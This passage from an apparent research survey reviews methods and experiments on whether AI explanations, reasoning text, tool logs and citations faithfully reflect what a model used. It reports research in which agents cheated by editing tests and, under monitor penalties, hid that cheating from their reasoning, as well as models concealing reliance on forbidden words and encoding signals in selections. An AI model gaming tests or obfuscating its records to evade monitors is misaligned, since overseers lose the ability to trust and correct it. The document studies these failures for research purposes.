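A selector can send a code through its choice of features only if the reader learns that code. Jethani and colleagues therefore train a reader on random selections, in which each feature has a 50 percent chance of inclusion regardless of the input. The choice of features then carries no information, so the reader has to learn from their values. They call this reader EVAL-X when they use it to evaluate someone else's selector. In a second method, REAL-X, they train a new selector to do well with such a reader.

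The table gives the accuracy of four methods on handwritten digits. BASE-X is a jointly trained version of REAL-X that Jethani and colleagues built for comparison.

| Method | With its own reader | With the EVAL-X reader |
|---|---|---|
| L2X (one pixel) | 96.0% | 11.4% |
| INVASE | 93.1% | 50.3% |
| BASE-X | 92.8% | 56.9% |
| REAL-X | 93.8% | 86.7% |

L2X's accuracy falls almost to the 10 percent or so that guessing would achieve. Part of that drop may have occurred because the EVAL-X reader was trained on random halves of the 784 pixels, about 392 at a time, and practically never on a single pixel. But even a reader trained on single pixels would hardly have done well, because one pixel reveals so little.

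REAL-X also selected the branch-deciding feature every time in the artificial datasets. On chest X-rays, two radiologists ranked the four methods by whether the selected regions were enough to diagnose an enlarged heart. REAL-X had an average rank of 1.08, and the others ranged from 2.29 to 3.57.

Puli and colleagues found that REAL-X can still encode when it may select only one feature. They built images from four patches, two showing a colour and two showing an animal, and the colour determined which animal picture set the label. Restricted to one patch, REAL-X used the colour to choose the right animal picture and left the colour out of the selection, on every image in the dataset. The model that read the selection had not learned a code and predicted the label better from the relevant picture. A tight limit on the size of the record can therefore hide the reason for a choice even when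 the reader responds only to the record's contents.

### Training the selector and reader separately

Another remedy is to prevent the selector from adapting to the reader. Jain, Pinter and colleagues (2020) do this in *Learning to Faithfully Rationalize by Construction* with a design called FRESH. They train one model on full texts and use it to score each word's importance. An extractor keeps the highest-scoring words or the highest-scoring continuous passage, and a separate reader then trains only on these extracts.

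Separation reduced accuracy only slightly on most of the five datasets. On a scale where 1 is perfect, the best version scored 0.94 on long film reviews with 30 percent of the text, compared with 0.95 for a model given the full text. On single sentences from film reviews, it scored 0.81 against 0.90. It did better than the jointly trained 2016 design on four datasets and about equally well on the fifth.

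Jain and colleagues also gave the extracts to people, who can't have learned any code. People classified 92 percent of the film reviews correctly from continuous passages, which suggests that the extracts contained real evidence. But they also classified 84 percent correctly from random passages of the same length, so the selector's choices explain only part of that accuracy. On reading-comprehension questions, people scored 69 percent with FRESH's passages and 65 percent with random ones.

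Separate training removes the pressure to develop a code, but the selection can still carry the first model's decision. The disguised code of Zheng and colleagues has much the same structure, with a full-text classifier, a selection based on its prediction, and a reader trained afterwards. *Saliency Methods are Encoders* (2024) provides some evidence that this matters. In its tests of common methods for scoring importance on logically complex artificial data, a method's choice of which inputs to mask also carried information about the answer. On simple data, several of the methods rarely encoded information this way. Jain and colleagues acknowledge that FRESH can't show why it selected a particular passage.

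### Adding an opponent

Yu and colleagues add a second reader that receives only the words the selector drops. They train the selector to help the first reader and to leave the second with as little useful information as possible. If the selector passes on only a full stop, the second reader gets all the informative words, and the selector's score falls.

They tested this on a selector that received a prediction based on the full text, which makes a code especially easy to learn. Without the second reader, 68 percent of the words it selected fell within the passages that human annotators had marked as relevant. With it, the share rose to 86 percent, while accuracy fell only from 87.1 to 86.2 percent. But Zheng and colleagues point out that the selector can pass on all the informative words and also include its signal, such as one or two opening words. The second reader then finds nothing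 useful and the record looks thorough, but the first reader can still rely on the signal alone.

Other designs add an opponent trained to exploit the code. Chang and colleagues train one selector on positive reviews and another on negative ones, both to pick extracts that look as if they came from positive reviews. A full stop is useless as a signal for "positive" because the opponent can select one too. Their proof that this leads to meaningful selections assumes that word order doesn't matter and that words occur independently of each other, which isn't true of real sentences. Liu and colleagues use an opponent to find pieces of a text that make the reader give the wrong label, and then train the reader to treat those pieces as uninformative.

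*Interpretability Guarantees with Merlin-Arthur Classifiers* (Wäldchen et al., 2022) gives the same idea a more general guarantee. Arthur, the reader, receives features from either Merlin, who wants the correct answer, or Morgana, who wants a wrong one. Arthur doesn't know who sent them and may decline to answer. If Merlin's features almost never fail when Arthur and Morgana both play optimally, those features must determine the class on almost all inputs. This form of the guarantee assumes optimal play, as *Neural Concept Verifier* (2025) explains. Wäldchen and colleagues don't expect optimal play on complex data, so they also use measures of how well the players actually perform.

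### Measuring what remains

Puli and colleagues measure encoding directly instead of trying to train it away. Their score, STRIPE-X, starts with the EVAL-X score and subtracts a penalty:

STRIPE-X = EVAL-X − α × I(y; E | values)

The last term is the average amount of information that the choice adds about the label once the values are known, and it is zero only if the selection doesn't encode. With a large enough α, any selection that encodes provably scores below any that doesn't. On its own, EVAL-X doesn't guarantee this. In the animal-picture test, it rated two encoding selectors above a non-encoding one that always showed the same patch, whereas STRIPE-X ranked all three encoding selectors below it. The Llama 3 selections scored −2.78, far below −0.69, the lower limit for non-encoding selections in that task.

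The proof assumes exact probabilities, but in practice other models have to estimate them. Puli and colleagues warn that estimation errors can distort the score. For Llama 3, they used only the five most common selections. A search agent would be much harder to score, because the "selection" is the set of pages it opened, and the same set may never occur twice.

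## Experiments in which training works against the record

In the experiments where selectors learned codes, developers scored them on accuracy and, in some designs, brevity. A developer can also score a model on what its record shows, for example to make a hiring model appear to ignore gender. *Learning to Deceive with Attention-Based Explanations* (Pruthi, Gupta and colleagues, 2019) tested this kind of training on models with soft attention. At the time, many researchers treated attention weights as an explanation of what a model had relied on.

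### A penalty on attention to forbidden words

For each task, Pruthi and colleagues chose a set of forbidden words and added a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

R = −λ log(1 − Σᵢ αᵢmᵢ)

Here αᵢ is the attention weight on word i, and mᵢ is 1 if the word is forbidden and 0 if it isn't. The sum is the total attention on forbidden words. The penalty is about 0.69λ when this total is 0.5, and about 0.001λ when it is 0.001. The formula has no term for whether the words affect the prediction.

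They used four classification tasks, in which a model had to:

- tell physicians from surgeons in short biographies, with gender words such as "she" and "Mr." forbidden (the researchers removed most female surgeons and male physicians, which made gender a useful clue)
- identify a person's gender from a Wikipedia biography, with the same kind of words forbidden
- judge whether a film review was positive, with the whole review forbidden and only an unrelated Wikipedia sentence allowed
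- predict from a recommendation letter whether a student was admitted to graduate school, with the student's rank and percentile forbidden

The table gives results for a recurrent model with the weaker of two penalties (λ = 0.1). "Attention" is the share of attention on forbidden words.

| Task | Accuracy with forbidden words removed | Accuracy, no penalty | Attention, no penalty | Accuracy, penalty | Attention, penalty |
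|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Occupation | 93.3% | 96.4% | 50.3% | 96.4% | 0.08% |
| Gender | 63.3% | 100% | 96.8% | 100% | under 0.000001% |
| Film reviews | 49.1% | 76.9% | 77.7% | 60.6% | 0.04% |
| Letters | 74.7% | 77.5% | 4.9% | 76.9% | 3.9% |

The gender task is the clearest case. A model that gets every answer right must be using the pronouns, because without them it gets 63 percent. In the occupation task the margin is only three points, but the model kept all of it under the penalty. In the letters task, however, the model may have stopped using rank and percentile. With a penalty ten times as strong, attention to them fell below 0.01 percent and accuracy fell to 74.2 percent, about what the model achieves without them. An auditor cannot tell from a low attention weight alone whether the model still relies on a word.

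Pruthi and colleagues also showed three graduate students occupation predictions, with words highlighted according to attention. The students thought gender had influenced 66 percent of the ordinary model's predictions and none of the penalized model's, although both models used gender. They rated the penalized model's highlights almost as trustworthy as the ordinary ones, at 2.67 against 3.00 on a four-point scale. A rival method, which pushed attention as far as possible from its original pattern, scored only 1.00 because it usually highlighted a single irrelevant word. The sample is tiny, but the result makes sense because the penalty removed the highlights from gendered words and left plausible ones such as "medicine" in place.

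### Where a bottleneck has to sit

A forbidden word could still influence the recurrent model because the model reads a biography in both directions before the attention step. The numbers that represent "practices" can therefore already contain information from the "Ms." nearby. When Pruthi and colleagues set the attention on gender words to exactly zero after training, this model still identified gender correctly more than 99 percent of the time.

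A simpler model applied attention to word vectors that had not yet been mixed. The same operation reduced its accuracy to about 50 percent. This model had kept its accuracy under the penalty by enlarging the vectors of the gender words. This works because, in soft attention, a weight of 0.01 on a value of 100 contributes as much as a weight of 0.5 on a value of 2.

Enlarging a few vectors didn't work for the film reviews. Under the stronger penalty, the simple model's attention to the review fell from 48.4 to 8.7 percent, and its accuracy fell from 70.7 to 48.4 percent, which is chance. The recurrent model's accuracy also dropped, to about 61 percent. Only BERT, a much larger language model, stayed above 90 percent. Pruthi and colleagues suspect that the two small models lacked the capacity to classify the reviews accurately while keeping attention to them low. The task may also matter, since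 sentiment depends on thousands of words and gender on only a handful.

An attention bottleneck therefore has to select pieces of the input before anything mixes them, and it has to give each dropped piece a weight of exactly zero. The patch-based game agent meets both conditions, as does a web agent whose software deletes lines before the acting model reads the page. Attention weights deep inside a language model meet neither condition.

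### Penalizing what the reasoning text admits

Developers training today's language models can penalize a record, leave it out of the score, or reward it for being faithful. Researchers have tried all three, mostly on the chain of thought.

Baker, Huizinga and colleagues at OpenAI studied the penalty in *Monitoring Reasoning Models for Misbehavior and the Risks of Promoting Obfuscation* (2025). During training, a model from the same family as o1 and o3-mini had found two ways to pass coding tests without solving the task. GPT-4o, used as a monitor, caught 95 percent of these cases when it read the model's reasoning and actions, and 60 percent when it read only the actions.

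Baker and colleagues trained a less advanced model to repair small codebases until all the tests passed. The agent could edit the tests, though it was instructed not to. They counted a solution as cheating if it passed but then failed once they restored the original tests. When rewarded only for passing the tests, the agent cheated more and more. It wrote about its plans so openly that GPT-4o, reading only the reasoning, eventually caught nearly every case.

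They then gave the reward only if the tests passed and the monitor found nothing suspicious in the reasoning. The resulting agent wrote more honest solutions than the first one and cheated less. But it still cheated at a significant rate, and the monitor now caught almost none of the cheating.

At first the penalty produced more honest solutions without increasing cheating. About a quarter of the way through training, cheating began to rise quickly among the solutions that the monitor accepted. Baker and colleagues could see this because they had an independent measure of cheating. A developer who was tempted by the early gains and had no such measure would see only that the monitor had stopped raising alarms, and might well take that as good news.

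The experiment has two limits that make its result less discouraging for access records. The monitor read only the model's reasoning, and the cheating was simple enough to need little thought. Editing a test file is also a tool call, so a harness that logs file edits would have recorded every such edit, even after the penalty made the model's own account of its work unreliable.

Skaf, McCarthy and colleagues (2025) later found a similar result in a small open model, reported in *Large language models can learn and generalize steganographic chain-of-thought under process supervision*. Penalized words disappeared from the model's reasoning, but the model kept using that reasoning to solve its tasks.

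### Rewarding only the answer

Most training for reasoning scores only the final answer, not the reasoning text. In *Outcome Rewards Do Not Guarantee Verifiable or Causally Important Reasoning*, Yu, Tartaglini and colleagues (2026) measured how this affects the reasoning text. They trained Qwen2.5-3B, a small open model, on 40 kinds of puzzle, including matrix manipulation, geometry and small sudokus.

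To find out whether an answer depends on the reasoning, they cut the text off after each token k and forced the model to answer at once. If p_k is the probability of the model's eventual answer at that point, and p_T its probability after the full text of T tokens, their score is

CIR = (1/T) Σₖ JS(p_k, p_T)

where JS is a measure of distance that is zero when the two probabilities are equal. If the answer has a probability of 0.95 before the reasoning starts and stays there, the score is zero, and the text made no difference.

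After training, this score had fallen on 19 of the 40 tasks, and on 18 it ended below 0.1. A second score, which measures whether another model can work out an answer from the reasoning alone, fell on 17 tasks. Accuracy often rose despite these declines. In matrix manipulation, for instance, the model's answers improved while its reasoning shrank to a vague plan.

Yu and colleagues suspected that the model didn't need to reason on such tasks, so they trained it again to answer directly. Where both scores had ended low, direct answering worked about as well as reasoning. On the other tasks, training with reasoning did 18 percentage points better. So the text lost its connection to the answer mainly on tasks the model could do without it. An answer-only reward does nothing to keep the text tied to the answer, but it doesn't work against the record as a penalty does, and on about half the tasks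 the first score didn't fall at all.

*Reward Modeling for Reinforcement Learning-Based LLM Reasoning* (2026), a survey, describes a somewhat more favorable pattern, in which faithfulness improves at first under answer-only rewards and then levels off well short of complete. The supporting evidence uses a narrower measure, whether the reasoning mentions a cue that influenced the answer. A model could improve on that measure while its reasoning on easy puzzles stopped contributing to its answers, so the two findings don't contradict each other.

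Scoring the output can also change the reasoning indirectly. *A Concrete Roadmap towards Safety Cases based on Chain-of-Thought Monitoring* (2025) describes two ways this "feedback spillover" can happen. First, if a statement in the reasoning makes a penalized statement in the output more likely, training reduces both. Second, the model uses the same weights to produce both kinds of text, so a habit learned in one can carry over to the other. A developer who penalizes any mention of cheating in final answers may find that such mentions also disappear from the reasoning, while the cheating continues.

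Penalizing long reasoning does milder damage to the record. In *Monitorability Is Trainable*, Anwar, Bakker and colleagues (2026) trained GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, to reason more briefly on science questions. A judge model rated the reasoning's completeness and readability on a scale from 0 to 4, and the average fell from 3.79 to 3.48 after 200 training steps. The loss is modest, but developers have a strong commercial reason to want shorter reasoning, and they could weaken the record without intending to.

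### Image crops that contribute nothing

The most relevant experiments on tool calls use models that answer questions about large pictures. The model can request a crop, and the software cuts out that region and returns it enlarged. The log contains both the coordinates and the image, which makes it a nearly ideal record of what the model accessed.

In *CodeV*, Hou, Xu and colleagues (2025) tested two such agents, DeepEyes and Pixel-Reasoner, on questions about small objects. For the correct answers only, they had GPT-4o check whether any of the agent's crops contained the object in question. At least one crop did for 57 percent of DeepEyes's correct answers and 43 percent of Pixel-Reasoner's. In the rest, the agent had cropped the wrong part of the picture but still answered correctly, perhaps by guessing from the answer options.

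Hou and colleagues blame the reward, as does *FaithEyes* (2026) in more detail. Many developers give the agent a bonus whenever it answers correctly and has used a tool, so a useless crop gets the same bonus as a useful one. Others don't reward tool use at all, which leaves it unguided.

*CodeV* addresses this by using a judge model to reward each crop that contains useful evidence. The judge receives the question and the crop but not the agent's reasoning, so fluent commentary can't affect its rating. By Hou and colleagues' own measure, this made the crops much more relevant without reducing accuracy. But a relevant crop may still have had no effect on the answer.

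Peng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *When Should a VLM Look?*, tested for this effect directly. They stop the agent just before a call and compare three ways of continuing. The agent answers at once, or receives the crop it asked for, or receives random patches of the same size from the same picture. Let U be the probability that the model gives to the correct option. Then

D = U(real crop) − U(answer at once)

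E = U(real crop) − average U(random patches)

A call was needed if D, the gain in U over making no call, is clearly above zero. The agent used the crop if E, the gain in U over random patches, is clearly above zero. Suppose U is 0.50 without the call, 0.55 with random patches and 0.90 with the real crop. Then D is 0.40 and E is 0.35, so the call was needed and the agent used the crop. If U were 0.89 with random patches instead, E would be only 0.01, and the crop in the log would have contributed almost nothing.

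Rewarding relevance was evidently not enough to ensure that calls passed these tests. On three benchmarks, 52 to 74 percent of the released CodeV model's calls failed at least one test, compared with 82 to 87 percent for DeepEyes.

### Paying for calls that mattered

Peng and colleagues then added their tests to the reward. A call that passes both tests earns a bonus if the final answer is correct, and the bonus grows with the smaller of D and E. Any other call reduces the reward by 0.05 points. An agent can make at most six calls, so the penalties never exceed 0.3 points and a correct answer always scores higher than a wrong one.

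Copies of one model, based on Qwen2.5-VL-7B, were trained with different rewards but otherwise the same settings. The table gives their results on V*, a test with questions about small objects in large pictures.

| Reward | Accuracy | Calls per question | Calls that failed a test |
|---|---|---|---|
| None (before reinforcement learning) | 71.7% | 2.68 | 88.2% |
| Correct answer only | 80.1% | 1.84 | 82.1% |
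| Answer, with payment for used calls | 82.2% | 1.46 | 71.3% |
| Answer, with payment for needed calls | 84.3% | 1.65 | 65.0% |
| Answer, with charges but no bonus | 81.2% | 1.35 | 62.2% |
| Answer, with payment for calls both needed and used | 89.5% | 1.78 | 31.4% |

The answer-only reward reduced the number of calls and raised accuracy. It didn't make the record worse, but most of the remaining calls still didn't matter. The full reward also raised accuracy and produced about the same number of calls, but far more of them mattered. A faithful record therefore need not reduce performance, at least where the model actually has to look.

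The last column uses the same tests as the reward, so a low figure is partly what the training aimed for, as Peng and colleagues acknowledge. They also ran a check that doesn't use the pass mark. They stopped each agent after its first call and compared its accuracy when given the real crop and when given a random patch. Accuracy was 11 percentage points higher with the real crop for the agent trained with the full reward, but less than 2 points higher for the agent trained on answers alone, which is good evidence of a real change.

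But the reward also makes auditing harder, because it penalizes the agent for looking something up when it could already answer. A pharmacist's agent trained this way would learn to skip the interaction page whenever it was confident of the tenfold figure, and the log would then contain nothing about the decision. A hospital that wanted a lookup for every drug question would have to require it separately.

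The method also needs an uninformative substitute for what the tool returns. A random patch works for pictures, but it is less obvious what an uninformative page should look like for a search engine, and Peng and colleagues leave that question open. *Beyond Correctness* (2025) instead defines how a search agent should behave. Each query should follow from a gap in the agent's preceding thoughts, the next thoughts should make proper use of the results, and the answer should rest on everything gathered. These requirements are sensible, but an agent could meet all of them by recalling the interaction, writing that it needs a source and then finding one.

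### Repairing reasoning text

Rewards for faithfulness also work on reasoning text, within limits. When Yu and colleagues added their dependence score to the reward, the answer depended more on the reasoning, the reasoning became easier to check, and accuracy stayed about the same. Giving the model 64 worked examples from a stronger model before training also helped, raising the score from about 0.05 to about 0.4 on eight tasks where it had collapsed.

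Anwar and colleagues asked whether such training can undo damage from a penalty. For each prompt x, the model writes n chains of thought, z₁ to zₙ, each followed by an output. The reward for an output o that followed the chain z is

r = (1/|o|) [ log π(o | x, z) − log( (1/n) Σₖ π(o | x, zₖ) ) ]

where π is the model's probability for the output and |o| is its length in tokens. Suppose a one-token answer has a probability of 0.8 after its own chain of thought and 0.2, 0.1 and 0.1 after three others. The average is 0.3, and the reward is log(0.8/0.3) ≈ 0.98. If the answer is equally likely after all four, the reward is zero. The model does well only when its reasoning makes a difference to what follows. A further constraint discourages it from changing what a given chain of thought leads to, so it can't easily score by inventing a private code.

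The experiment started with a copy of Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct that earlier training against a monitor had damaged. This model cheated on 86.3 percent of programming tasks, and the monitor caught 1.4 percent of the cheating. After the repair, the model cheated on 26.6 percent of tasks, and the monitor caught 37.4 percent of the cheating. False alarms rose only from 2.9 to 3.9 percent. Training the model merely to write reasoning of the same length brought the catch rate to 3.9 percent.

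The repair helped, but the monitor still missed more than 60 percent of the remaining cheating, and Anwar and colleagues say that nobody yet knows how well the gains will last through further training. On three safety benchmarks, monitors became better at predicting unsafe answers from the reasoning. By the researchers' measure, however, the reasoning influenced the answers no more than before, so it may not explain them any better.

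These experiments explore tool logs much less than reasoning text. Peng and colleagues studied answer-only rewards and rewards for faithfulness, but only for image crops; the next section discusses answer-only rewards for retrieval, along with citations. Nobody appears to have repeated Baker and colleagues' experiment with a penalty on incriminating log entries. An agent can't reword an entry that the harness writes, so it would have to make different calls to avoid the penalty. It might then behave better, or it might get the same information by a route that the log doesn't cover.

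### Keeping the record out of the reward

If penalties make reasoning text a less reliable record, developers can choose not to score it. Baker and colleagues recommend this even if it makes the model perform somewhat worse, a loss they call a "monitorability tax". If users need presentable reasoning, a separate model can write them a summary and leave the original unchanged.

Laboratories have found it harder to keep a model's reasoning hidden from the reward function than to adopt a policy of doing so. Most of the details come from Redwood Research, an AI safety group. Its *Anthropic repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes* reports that Anthropic disclosed, in its risk update for Claude Mythos Preview, that a technical error had exposed the reasoning to the reward function in about 8 percent of training episodes. The same error affected Claude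 Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. The system card for Opus 4.6 had already reported another error, which affected fewer than 0.01 percent of samples, concentrated near the end of training. With the earlier Opus 4, the reasoning seems to have been exposed because it was unclear whether keeping it out was a priority.

Redwood Research estimates that reading 100 random inputs to the reward function would probably have revealed the larger error. That error affected 8% of episodes, so the chance that 100 random samples would include no affected episode is 0.92¹⁰⁰, or about 1 in 4,000. The same check would have missed the smaller error at least 99 times in 100. An intervention test, which changes only the reasoning in a stored episode and checks whether the reward changes, is more sensitive.

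The same post praised OpenAI for apparently having avoided the problem. OpenAI then built an automatic detector, scanned its past training and found that it had made the mistake too. Redwood Research's *A review of “Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL”* assesses the company's report. During part of the training of several models, the models grading their transcripts could read their reasoning. For GPT-5.4 Thinking, the affected grader scored 1.5 percent of the episodes.

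OpenAI concluded that this had probably done little harm. Access to the reasoning had no easily measurable effect on the grades, and a general score for how well monitors can use the reasoning stayed about constant. The company also repeated the training for GPT-5.4 Instant and found no effect on that score. In further experiments, nearly all with more affected samples than any released model, the measured properties of the reasoning didn't change substantially.

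Redwood Research mostly agrees, and its reviewer says the evidence removed about 80 percent of the concern the incident would otherwise have caused. The remaining doubt is about rare events. Suppose the model mentioned a worrying goal in one of every thousand affected episodes, and the grader lowered its grade only in those episodes. The model might learn to leave out such remarks, while the average grade and the general score would hardly change. The reviewer puts the chance of something like this at perhaps 3 percent. Outsiders can't easily narrow that estimate because the amount of training is a commercial secret.

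Both posts suggest that spillover from outputs could be a larger source of pressure than accidental grading. Companies also train new models on text from older ones, which can pass on the older models' habits. Baker and colleagues add that if developers fix only the flaws that a monitor finds in the reasoning, the remaining cheating will tend to be the kind that doesn't show up there. They had found no evidence of this effect in their own training, but the pressure exists even when no grader reads a chain of thought.

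Keeping a tool log out of the reward is even harder. Searches and crops take time and money, so developers have ordinary reasons to penalize them, and the penalty has to be the right size. In one variant of Peng and colleagues' training, a standard rescaling step distorted the balance between the penalties and the reward for a correct answer. The agent's tool calls fell to 0.78 per question, and its average accuracy over seven benchmarks ended at 64.5 percent, slightly below its starting level.

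## Tests of whether cited passages produced the answer

A citation names the passage that a sentence supposedly came from. Intervention tests on the passages can check whether it really did.

### Correct citations and faithful ones

Most citation checks test only whether the passage supports the sentence. *VeriCite* (Qian, Fan and colleagues, 2025), for example, uses a model trained to judge whether one text implies another, and discards any sentence that its cited passages don't imply. Commercial systems can score well on support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) reports that, in a 2025 benchmark, 78 percent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent from Claude with search were supported.

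Wallat and colleagues call a citation correct if the cited passage supports the statement, and faithful if the passage also influenced it. This rules out post-rationalized citations, which a model adds to back up a fact it recalled.

Some systems generate an answer first and then search for pages to cite. Those citations cannot be faithful, because the pages were retrieved too late to influence the answer. When the model already has the passages and writes the citations along with the answer, the citations may or may not be faithful.

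A citation that fails the support check is stronger evidence about whether the model used the passage than one that passes. *DS@GT ARC at LongEval* (2026) measured how well cited passages supported the claims in answers to scientific questions. GPT-5.5 scored 0.417, while a pipeline that checks and corrects its own output scored 0.758. The paper concludes that leading models answered mostly from what they had memorised. This is plausible, since a passage can hardly have produced a claim it doesn't contain, but some of the claims may have come from other passages the model didn't cite.

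### Planting a few words

To test citations that look correct, Wallat and colleagues devised a planting test:

1. The model answers a question from several passages and cites them.
2. The tester copies a few words of the answer into a passage that the model did not cite for that statement.
3. The model answers again, and the tester checks whether it now cites the altered passage.

The original source is still in the input and still supports the statement, so a model that cites the source it used should keep citing it.

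In one example, Khan and Bhuyan asked a model who plays the Joker in *The Dark Knight*. It answered "Heath Ledger" and cited passage 1, from an article about Ledger. Passage 4 summarised the plot of a Batman cartoon and mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. Khan and Bhuyan then added four words from the model's answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of passage 4. The model gave the same answer but cited passage 4.

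Wallat and colleagues ran the original test on Command R+, a 104-billion-parameter model that Cohere trained to answer from sources. When they planted words in passages that the model had rated as relevant but never cited, it cited those passages 57 percent of the time. The figure was 55 percent for passages it had cited for something else and 12 percent for random passages.

### The run without planting

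An altered passage might have attracted a citation anyway, so Khan and Bhuyan added a control run with the same passages but without the planted words. Their measure is

Attr = P(cites the passage | words planted) − P(cites the passage | no words planted)

They tested Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, a small open model, and three search agents that other teams had trained from it. They used about 500 questions from each of four datasets. Natural Questions, QAMPARI and HAGRID draw on Wikipedia, and RAGTruth uses other web text. A keyword search selected five passages for each question, and every model received the same five. The models had to end each sentence with exactly one citation. The planted words were always the sentence's longest run of four consecutive words, measured in letters. Since the second answer could be worded differently, a program found the sentence in it closest to the original and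 checked that sentence's citation.

In the main version of the test, the researchers put the words into a retrieved passage that the model didn't cite. The control rate must be zero because, without the planted words, the input is the same as before, and the model repeats its first answer because it is set to choose the most probable token every time. The base model followed the planted words for 14.0 percent of claims on Natural Questions, 9.1 percent on QAMPARI, 14.8 percent on HAGRID and 2.9 percent on RAGTruth. The rate on RAGTruth was much lower for all four models, and Khan and Bhuyan can't say whether this is due to the type of text or the longer answers.

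The control matters more in other versions. The table shows the base model's results on Natural Questions.

| Passage that receives the words | Citation rate with planting | Citation rate without planting | Difference (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Retrieved but uncited | 14.0% | 0% | +14.0 |
| Swapped in from another question | 10.8% | 0% | +10.8 |
| Cited for another sentence, counting any citation | 84.1% | 100% | −15.9 |
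| Cited for another sentence, counting only the tested claim | 13.0% | 0% | +13.0 |

The raw rate in the third row ranged from 79 to 90 percent across the four datasets. It is this high because the researchers selected passages that the model already cited somewhere in its answer, and planting made citations of these passages less common. When the researchers counted only citations attached to the tested claim, they found an effect of 11 to 20 points, although only RAGTruth had enough questions for a reliable estimate.

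The original 57 percent is still about four times the highest rate for this base model, 14.8 percent. The missing control probably doesn't explain the gap, because those passages had also gone uncited before the planting. Different counting methods may explain some of it. Wallat and colleagues counted only second answers that repeated the original statement, about two-thirds of the total, while Khan and Bhuyan counted all of them. In their control runs, 60 to 74 percent of answers repeated the four words, so counting only those might raise the 14.8 percent to about 25 percent at most.

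The rest of the gap may come from the models or from the citation format. Command R+ can cite several passages for one phrase, so a planted passage can gain a citation without displacing another. Khan and Bhuyan allowed only one citation per sentence. Running both formats on the same model would show how much of the gap comes from the format.

### Search agents trained to answer correctly

The three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search, were trained by reinforcement learning with rewards for correct final answers (and, for R-Search, also for steps of its search). Because all three started from the base model's weights, Khan and Bhuyan could check whether this training had changed how the agents cite. The table shows how often each model followed the planted words in the main version of the test.

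| Dataset | Base model | Search-R1 | ReSearch | R-Search |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 12.8% | 14.1% | 14.7% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 13.4% | 7.5% | 12.2% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 13.8% | 13.6% | 18.6% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 4.1% | 3.6% | 5.9% |

No agent cited detectably more faithfully than the base model. The only statistically significant difference was on RAGTruth, where R-Search scored 3.0 points worse. That difference was no longer significant under two alternative ways of running or scoring the test. This makes sense because these rewards don't depend on whether a citation points to the right passage.

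The study could reliably detect changes of about seven points. That would rule out a large improvement, but seven points is half the base rate on Natural Questions and HAGRID, so if training had removed a quarter of the misdirected citations, the study could easily have missed it.

The agents had also learned to search repeatedly, but in this test they received five passages and could not search for more. Search-R1 declined to answer 52 percent of the QAMPARI questions, compared with 37 percent for the base model, perhaps because it would normally have searched again. Fixed passages were necessary for a fair comparison, but an agent that chooses its own searches might cite differently. All the models are small, so the rates are weak evidence about the much larger models in commercial products.

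*Beyond Correctness* examined versions of Search-R1 and ReSearch that ran their own searches. A judge model assessed whether the agent's reasoning after each set of results made proper use of them. On Natural Questions, Search-R1's reasoning passed 69 percent of the time and ReSearch's 71 percent. On HotpotQA, where questions require several facts, the figures were 56 and 59 percent. The agents' search queries usually followed from the reasoning that preceded them.

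A version of Search-R1 with an extra reward for correct formatting answered about as accurately, but only 24 percent of its reasoning passed on either dataset. It often wrote the next query without discussing the results it had received. An auditor could see every page in the agent's log, but would find almost nothing in its reasoning about what it took from them.

The paper's training method, VERITAS, adds a small reward for reasoning that uses the results. Across seven datasets, it raised the average score for this reasoning from 0.61 to 0.70 and accuracy from 43.1 to 44.7 percent. The same model supplied the reward and graded the finished agents, so the agents may partly have learned to produce reasoning that this model scores highly. When the reward applied from the start of training, the reasoning score reached 0.77 but accuracy was only 43.3 percent, which the paper interprets as gaming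 the reward. VERITAS therefore rewards only correct answers at first and phases in the reward for reasoning.

### What a moved citation proves

In the Heath Ledger example, the article about Ledger was in the input both times. The model may have taken his name from it in both runs and then chosen the citation separately, by looking for matching words. If so, only the second citation was wrong. The change in citation shows that surface wording affects which source the model cites, but it doesn't quite prove that the first passage went unused.

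Khan and Bhuyan also suggest that citing passage 4 could count as following instructions. Their prompt told the model to answer only from the numbered passages, and after the planting, passage 4 did contain words from the answer. They haven't checked by hand how often this reading fits. Wallat and colleagues acknowledge a related assumption in their test, that adding irrelevant text doesn't change how the model arrives at its answer.

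A citation that stays in place doesn't prove faithfulness either. Suppose the pharmacist's agent recalls the tenfold figure for simvastatin and clarithromycin from memory and cites the interaction page because it fits. A tester who plants "raises simvastatin exposure tenfold" in a page about hay fever may find that the citation doesn't move, because the interaction page is a better match. The agent would pass the test even though the interaction page had contributed nothing to its answer. The true share of post-rationalized citations could therefore be higher or lower than the planting rate.

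A more direct test would edit the facts in the cited passage itself, as Crespin and colleagues did with KARLA's database entries.

### How one model decides to cite

van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, looked for the parts of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, a small open model, that control citation. They gave it simple questions, such as what the capital of Uganda is, with one short document. The document either contained the answer or stated an unrelated fact, and the prompt asked for a citation only if the document was relevant.

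They then copied internal values from one run into the other, a technique called activation patching. For each run, they took the model's score for opening a citation bracket and subtracted its score for ending the sentence. With this difference written as d, the effect of a patch is

(d_patched − d_irrelevant) / (d_relevant − d_irrelevant)

If d is 3 with the relevant document, −1 with the irrelevant one and 1 after a patch, the result is 0.5, so the patch restored half the tendency to cite.

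The results suggest that the model cites largely by matching names. An early layer processes "Uganda" in the document, and the result carries over to "Uganda" in the question. Swapping the internal values at "Uganda" in the question was enough to restore or disrupt the citation, even though the question's wording is the same in both runs. The values at the position where the model gives its answer were not among the most decisive, although one would expect them to matter if the model cited the document because it had used it.

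When the model had failed to cite a relevant document, a 20 percent amplification of the components that favour citation restored more than 90 percent of the missing citations and hardly affected the answers. This is good evidence that partly separate processes can produce the model's answer and determine whether it cites a document. It may also explain the planting results, since planted words often include a name from the question or answer.

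However, van Dort and Heuss didn't trace how the model produced its answers, so they can't say whether those came from the document or the model's weights. Their irrelevant documents were random facts, so the model may have been able to distinguish them from relevant ones just by matching names. A document about Uganda's rivers would have been a harder test. The main analysis also covers only one model with one document at a time.

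### Removing and replacing the source

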